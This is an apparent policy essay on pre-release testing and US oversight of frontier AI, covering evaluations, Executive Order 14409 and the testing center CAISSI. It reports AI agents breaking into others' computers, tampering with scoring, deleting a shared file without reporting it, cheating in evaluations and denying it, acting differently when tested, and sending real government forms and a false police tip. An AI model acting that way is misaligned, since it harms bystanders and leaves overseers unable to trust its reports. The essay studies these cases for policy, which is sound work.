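Employees can inform an outside examiner only if they can speak freely, which is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, attracted so much attention. On October 1, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported the company's statement that an investigation had confirmed violations of its policies. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR had published its report in late August.

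OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specifics or connect the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said that the company had cited her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter of October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had been given the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to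 keep models monitorable. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material and understood that senior OpenAI figures supported the work. All three denied leaking a story about Astra to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish without exposing employees' private affairs or confidential information, which it is entitled to protect. The researchers have an obvious interest in an account that favors them. Whoever is right, their former colleagues will say less to outside evaluators if they can't tell what they are allowed to share, and the three researchers wrote that this was already happening.

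A pre-release test wouldn't have settled the dispute, but it might have prevented it if the law had given the examiner a right to certain information and protected the employees who supplied it. Korbak could then have pointed to a statute, whereas by the researchers' account, OpenAI's policies for the investigation were still being written while they worked on it.

### Do companies already have enough reason to be careful?

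Opponents of regulation reply that reputation, customers, the courts and companies' own safety frameworks already restrain developers. An AI company that caused a disaster would lose its customers and its best researchers, and perhaps face criminal charges. This must be partly right, since developers spend a great deal on tests that no law requires.

Concern for its reputation changed OpenAI's behavior, but only after the Hugging Face scandal. The company then published embarrassing cases, blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. But a company's reputation suffers only from what people find out, so wanting to protect it can also be a reason to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the wiki.

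Customers can stop paying for a model that fails them. But Hugging Face, Services Australia and the owners of the wiki and the wallet were all harmed as bystanders, and bystanders can't put that pressure on a company. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into someone else's computer, businesses that were happy with the agents had little reason to leave.

Lawsuits by bystanders may be enough to deter harms of ordinary size. If a court made OpenAI pay for the emptied wallet, OpenAI would have a good reason to prevent the next case. But no court can collect $500 billion from a company worth $100 billion. In the illustration, a 1% risk would deter the company only if it stood to lose more than $200 billion. Victims also have to learn what happened and prove who caused it, and Services Australia learned of its own breach only because OpenAI told it.

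Companies have sometimes held back without being ordered to, which is the best evidence in their favor. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for part of September. In an earlier case, OpenAI stopped using a model internally until it had built new safeguards, and published a detailed account. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger TheZvi, a frequent critic of the company, praised both the pause and the disclosure, but doubted that better safeguards could make up for a model that ignores its instructions whenever they get in its way.

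These cases show that companies won't release just anything that makes money. They are less useful for deciding whether companies release too much, because companies would show some restraint even if the argument for outside review is right. The company in the illustration holds back whenever the risk exceeds 2%. The disagreement is about risks between 0.6% and 2%, and examples of restraint at higher risks don't show what companies do in that range. The Mythos case also supports the premise about rivals. GPT-5.5 soon caught up, so Anthropic's caution gave the public some extra time but not lasting protection. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in.

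A safety framework could in principle solve this by committing the company in advance to a stricter limit than the most profitable one. But the company can change its own limit, and it is most likely to want to when a rival is ahead. Many executives might welcome a rule that also bound their competitors, since it would remove the main disadvantage of waiting.

### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that most Americans want more regulation of AI but don't have much faith in the government to do it well. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults. In it, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little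 or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question states this trade-off, it is a better test than asking whether people like safety. But it combines safety with data security, which is popular for other reasons, and doesn't cover whether an agency should be able to block a model. About seven in ten respondents also said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds about the companies, the government or both.

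## Can testing before release show that a model is safe?

Testing can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it's safe. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer network during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or another try.

Evaluators run three main kinds of test. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as hack a network or help make a biological weapon. Evaluators usually switch off the model's safeguards first, because someone who stole the model could do the same. Safeguard tests measure how often people who want to misuse a model get past its training and filters. Conduct tests measure what a model does when its user has an honest purpose, for instance whether an agent cheats on its task or exceeds its permissions.

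The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 models on November 17, covers all three. A reviewer needs all three because a good result in one reveals little about the others. For example, nobody asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so a perfect score on a safeguard test would not have ruled out the break-in.

### A hacking test from design to verdict

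The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so AISI needed a harder simulation.

AISI spent five months on the new network, Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier networks for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy and followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies, so a model could get in only through a weakness the designers had overlooked.

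AISI then gave the task to three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

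If the 12 runs were independent, 12 successes would let AISI be 95% confident that the model succeeds at this task at least 78% of the time. Twelve failures would have been much less informative, because a model that succeeds 22% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row. At $168 a try, a criminal with a success rate of one in five would pay about $840 per successful break-in.

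Even so, the result doesn't mean that anyone can use GPT-6.2 Astra to hack a company. The simulated network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. Real defenders might notice an intruder within 15 hours, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face. The test showed that those safeguards matter a great deal, but it didn't measure how well they work.

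### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological dangers are harder to test because a language model can't use laboratory equipment. Evaluators often rely on written questions, on which leading models outperform experts, and then have to guess how much the answers would help someone working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of its kind, which measured this help directly.

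The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that represented steps in producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

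Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that gap could be due to chance. Its members also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

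The similar completion rates are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what untrained people could do, but weak evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also left out experts, who might have gained more from the models because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the organizers supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. The models of December 2026 are several generations newer than those tested, so a regulator could not use the result to clear them.

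### An outside comparison of safeguards and cheating

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. A regulator could use such a tracker to compare models, which is difficult when every developer designs its own tests.

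In one safeguard test, Gray Swan uses known tricks to ask models for help with biological weapons. The tricks worked in 2.9% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can keep trying, however. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 attempts on OpenAI's model and 11 on Google's.

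In practice, the attempts aren't independent. Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 2.8% worked. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only about a quarter ever succeeded. Some probably gave up early, but skill must vary widely too. For a safety review, what the best attackers can do matters more than the average attempt.

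Gray Swan's conduct test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work. It covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

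GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance, though the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, could be. Google's models differ from one another almost as much as the companies do, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A reviewer therefore has to test each model rather than rely on a company's record.

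An agent's behavior also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if they had also seen a reviewer accept the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how much they will cheat in a large team.

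### How much a clean record proves

If an evaluator runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The arithmetic is the same for a drug trial with 3,000 patients, but people use a popular AI model far more often than they take any drug. At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day.

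The true number of failures a day could be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. To rule out more than one a day, the evaluator would need about 30 million runs without a failure. That many runs may be affordable for short questions, but for long tasks that cost $168 each, like GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack on Zero Energy, they would cost about $5 billion.

Even the 0.1% figure depends on several assumptions. The runs must be independent, and 3,000 versions of one question are closer to a single test than to 3,000. The model must not change after testing. The grader must catch every failure, and if it misses half of them, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human and AI graders can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

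The most important assumption is that the test conditions match real use. If one use in 10,000 is an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, then with 10 million uses a day, attackers would succeed 100 times a day. Yet an evaluator who sampled 3,000 typical uses would have a 97% chance of seeing no failure, because the sample would probably contain no attacks. Evaluators therefore invent attacks. This gives them a failure rate per attack, but they still don't know how many attacks will come or how clever the attackers will be.

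### Why test results can mislead

A benchmark stops being useful when models complete nearly all of it, a problem researchers call saturation. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates the human times and then fits a curve to each model's results. If a model completes almost every task, METR can't tell from the curve where the model's ability ends. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

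METR added harder tasks for its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

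Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than $1 million. Tasks that require judgment are harder to grade, because people usually have to assess the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

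This uncertainty would cause trouble for a law that banned models above a fixed score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changed. With an error of that size, a model measured at 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Regulators could have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's score.

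Evaluators can also underestimate a model by failing to elicit its best performance, which researchers call weak elicitation. If AISI had stopped each Zero Energy run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes, since the fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to a model, and more practiced users might have got better help.

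Cheating can cause the opposite error. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. AISI ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest, in 7.8%, according to a Chinese account by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. Some models looked up the answers online or attacked computers outside the task, and they didn't always admit it when researchers asked. AISI has people check the records before it publishes a capability result. NIST, the US standards agency, found similar cases in which agents came across leaked answers, and cautioned that its search could have missed some.

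A model may also recognize that it is being tested, because test tasks often look tidier or stranger than real work. If it behaves better in tests than it would with customers, the results will make it look more trustworthy than it is. Evaluators can make the tasks more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, but those records don't exist until people are using the model.

Test results also go out of date. In the biology trial, general models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues point out that specialized systems have since made far fewer such errors. A model that was little help in the test could become more useful when someone connects it to better tools.

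Evaluators have little time to deal with any of this before a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and AISI published its findings on December 1. The biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish, so a trial like it could not fit into the 30-day federal review.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

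These problems are a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe. Testing is still useful, because most of these problems make a model look safer than it is. If a model does something dangerous even in a short test run by unskilled evaluators, the finding is usually valid once someone has ruled out cheating. A reviewer can act on it without knowing the exact risk.

A reviewer needs more than test scores to judge a model that has shown no alarming results or whose dangerous skills are already known. The developer can provide a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer makes one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The safety case should also state what would prove it wrong. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a step in this direction,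 the group's 2025 examination of GPT-5. METR combined its own tests with an automated review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, though it had to take OpenAI's word for some of the answers.

The developer of a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills could claim in a safety case that criminals will very rarely manage to break into company networks with the public version, but not that the model is unable to do so. To show that such break-ins would be very rare, the developer would need evidence that the safeguards stop most attackers, that monitoring catches most of the others before they do harm, and that thieves can't easily steal the weights.

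Suppose one determined attacker in ten gets past a model's safeguards and, in a separate test, the monitoring misses one attacker in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of attackers succeed. But an attacker who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces might fool both defenses, and if everyone who beats the first also beats the second, 10% succeed. The separate test scores are the same in both cases, so a reviewer should look hard for weaknesses that the two defenses share.

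This argument wouldn't work for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. The developer would instead have to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill, which is the kind of claim testing supports least well.

One weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the evidence. A regulator without its own experts may miss a bad assumption in a long document. Outside evaluators should therefore be able to repeat the important tests and design new ones.

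A regulator could reasonably demand a safety case today, as long as it didn't expect proof of safety or a precise probability of disaster. It could require capability tests with the safeguards off, and ask the developer to show that more time and better tools no longer improve the results much. Outside evaluators could get the same version of the model for weeks instead of days. The developer could report the number of runs, the grading method and the checks for cheating for each failure rate, and commit to repeating the tests after major changes.

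The regulator could then reject a case with an obvious gap. For example, if a model can break into a hardened network for $168 and its developer has tested its safeguards only against single attempts, the regulator could ask what happens when a skilled attacker tries a thousand times.

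## What can the US government do before a model is released?

As of December 2026, a federal official who wants to see a developer's safety case has to ask the developer for it. The government runs a small center that tests models by agreement with the companies, and it reviews new models under Executive Order 14409, which is a voluntary process. It has also held back particular models, as it did in June, but it has not published a rule for when it will do so.

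### A testing center with three names

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in May 2026. Google and Microsoft agreed to provide access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

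The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. The center kept its work on safety and vulnerabilities but would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

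The center's second name change followed a change in terminology and did not alter its job. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's promise. By October 12, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

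NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists many tasks for the center but no power to compel or forbid anything. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of skills that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last task is in tension with the testing, because foreign regulators could cite a report that an American model is dangerous as a reason to regulate it.

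CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The FDA collects almost $10 million in fees for two drug applications. If five developers each released four models a year, CAISSI could spend at most $500,000 on each model, with nothing left for foreign models or research. Paying people to attempt one new set of long test tasks could cost $1 million.

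### How Mythos changed the policy

In its first year, the second Trump administration treated AI safety rules mainly as a burden on companies. Its approach changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding software flaws.

Defenders such as hospitals can use this skill to find and repair flaws in their own systems, while criminals can use it to break in, so it matters a great deal who gets the model first. An administration that disliked regulation could therefore support early government access as a matter of national defense, without accepting that officials should judge whether products are safe. An arrangement with Anthropic alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos.

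In April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the testing center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days with new models. Trump abandoned that draft in May and signed a version with a 30-day limit on June 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

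The timing alone doesn't prove that Mythos caused the change, but the order's text also suggests it did. Most of it concerns computer security, and hacking is the only dangerous skill it directs agencies to measure. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review, though CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

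According to the Federal Register, the order gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. Three departments share the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the Commerce Department and several White House officials. The order doesn't name the testing center, though Reuters reported that the center plays a role in the framework.

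The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA, but not the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main civilian testers. The process is classified, so developers can't check their own models against the threshold unless officials share it. They can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.

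If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered three days would still comply. The order protects the developer's secrets and intellectual property. It doesn't specify whether officials receive a version with the safeguards off, which the British testers needed for their hacking tests, or any records of how the model behaved during training.

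The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might use covered models. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. These provisions are evidently meant mainly to give defenders a head start. But the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release, so a rural hospital might have a month or only a few hours to repair its systems.

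### What happens if a company declines or the tests go badly?

The order sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part and authorizes no mandatory license. It also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. Unlike an FDA reviewer's doubts about a drug, an NSA reviewer's doubts about a model have no legal effect under the order. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, the order itself would not stop the developer from releasing the model when the 30 days ended.

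A company that refuses might still suffer for it. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its commentary *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications". The directive about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after Trump signed the order, and TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* also mentions Trump's attempt to blacklist Anthropic. Other developers have presumably noticed these actions. By its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that felt pressured could not rely on it in court.

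Supporters and opponents of an approval regime both have reason to dislike this arrangement. The government may pressure a company to hold back a model without showing that the model fails a public standard, and it has no duty to act against a model that its own tests show is dangerous.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House declined to publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

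That preview had largely left out developers of open-source models. A small developer can't easily plan a release around rules that only its largest competitors have read. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that the secrecy helps the big companies, and reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the document published.

On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still not public. Within days the government handed over 132 pages of records.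 Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

The two sides also reached an agreement in September. But the administration declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by early November. Outsiders have therefore had to work out what the review involves mainly from the executive order.

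The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret, TechRadar reported. This is a good reason to hide the test tasks, as Gray Swan does with its own. Foreign governments might also learn from a published threshold which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. But nobody could use a list of participating companies, or the criteria for choosing trusted partners, to cheat on a test or break into a computer. The White House decided not to classify the framework, which suggests that much of it could be published safely.

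The case for voluntary terms is stronger. The order attributes American leadership in AI to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Officials designed the voluntary review in two months, while a general licensing power would need an act of Congress. Developers may also be more candid with officials who can't punish them for what they reveal. The drawback is that developers can decline a review, including those with alarming models, which need it most.

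### Should one official set the standard and apply it?

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 policy paper from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has a formal role in catching errors.

The order is less clear than the Federation's reading suggests. It has the director decide the threshold, but says only that developers may work with "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model crosses it. The reading is still plausible because the order names no other official to do this, and the unpublished framework may settle the question.

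The FDA also combines the two roles, but drug companies can read its standards. The combination is more worrying at the NSA because the benchmark is classified. If it omitted an important kind of attack, hardly anyone outside the government could point out the mistake.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers act as outside assessors. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The Federation accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money.

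These centers don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would have little reason to please the developers. They are less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Department of War, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at finding technical errors in the benchmark, but they might be less willing to say that the NSA's whole approach was wrong.

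### Whom does CAISSI answer to?

CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days, ABC News reported, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

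In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

In an Associated Press account that ABC News carried on November 8, two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a general statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence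 Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

CAISSI had less formal independence to lose than the dispute might suggest, because it already belonged to a department whose secretary the president can fire. The White House could always have influenced it. Informal reporting makes that influence quicker and harder to trace, because there may be no official record of who asked for a change. The halt in publication does more damage, because published methods and results let outside researchers spot conclusions that don't follow from the data, whoever the center's staff report to.

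It is also hard to predict which way political pressure would push the results. The administration wants American companies to move fast, which gives it a reason to play down dangers. But it has also been in open conflict with Anthropic, which could give it a reason to exaggerate the dangers of Anthropic's models.

### What the government learns only if companies tell it

The government's requests became firmer in the autumn. In early October, Anthropic told officials that one of its models had sent 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false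 tip about a murder.

The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had just created to coordinate AI policy, answered that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement named no penalty for companies that failed to disclose incidents. A few days later, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. Hoefer notes that NIST, the NSA and CISA then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

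Even a binding duty to report incidents might not have covered what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement on cryptography, they said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before making them public. They withheld their techniques and the names of the algorithms, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

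The government could act on the warning before the public heard about it. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

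This was a success for voluntary cooperation. The companies took a dangerous secret to the government and gave defenders time to prepare. But the October demand concerned incidents, and no model had broken into anything or harmed anyone. A review just before release might not have revealed the problem either, because the models were unreleased and their developers may never sell them. A benchmark might also have missed it, because testers can check whether a model finds flaws they have planted or already know about, but they can't write a test in advance for a mathematical weakness nobody has discovered.

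The danger in this case came from the models' findings, which could leak or be stolen even if the models never left the company. Two developers produced such findings independently, so a third may do so soon and may be less willing to contact the US government.

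## Why has Congress not created a regulator?

Only Congress can require all developers of frontier models to submit their models for outside review. Members of both parties have proposed safety laws since 2023, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none that required such review.

Since 2025, Congress has failed to create a regulator mostly because members who want safety rules disagree about whether federal law should displace state laws, known as preemption, and because President Trump has opposed binding rules. These obstacles don't explain why Congress failed to create one in 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the fight over state laws had barely begun.

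### Two years of hearings and briefings

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman propose licensing in May 2023. That September, they published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. The outline came closer to an FDA for AI than most of the bills that followed, but it had no legal text for the Senate to vote on.

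Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a separate AI framework in June 2023, and his group held closed briefings to make senators more comfortable with the subject. He expected each committee to help write the rules for its own area, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators recommended spending at least $32 billion to develop AI and put safeguards around it (Jalonick, 2024), but the committees still had to write the bills.

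*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls Schumer's decision to work behind closed doors a "consequential mistake". Open hearings might have built more public pressure, but a few Republican senators were a more direct cause of failure, according to Axios (2024). They stopped a bill that would have written the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into law. The bill had support from both parties and from industry, and its sponsors hoped to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass. One of the senators who opposed it was Ted Cruz, who saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. A Senate that couldn't agree to make a voluntary testing center permanent was not going to create a licensing agency.

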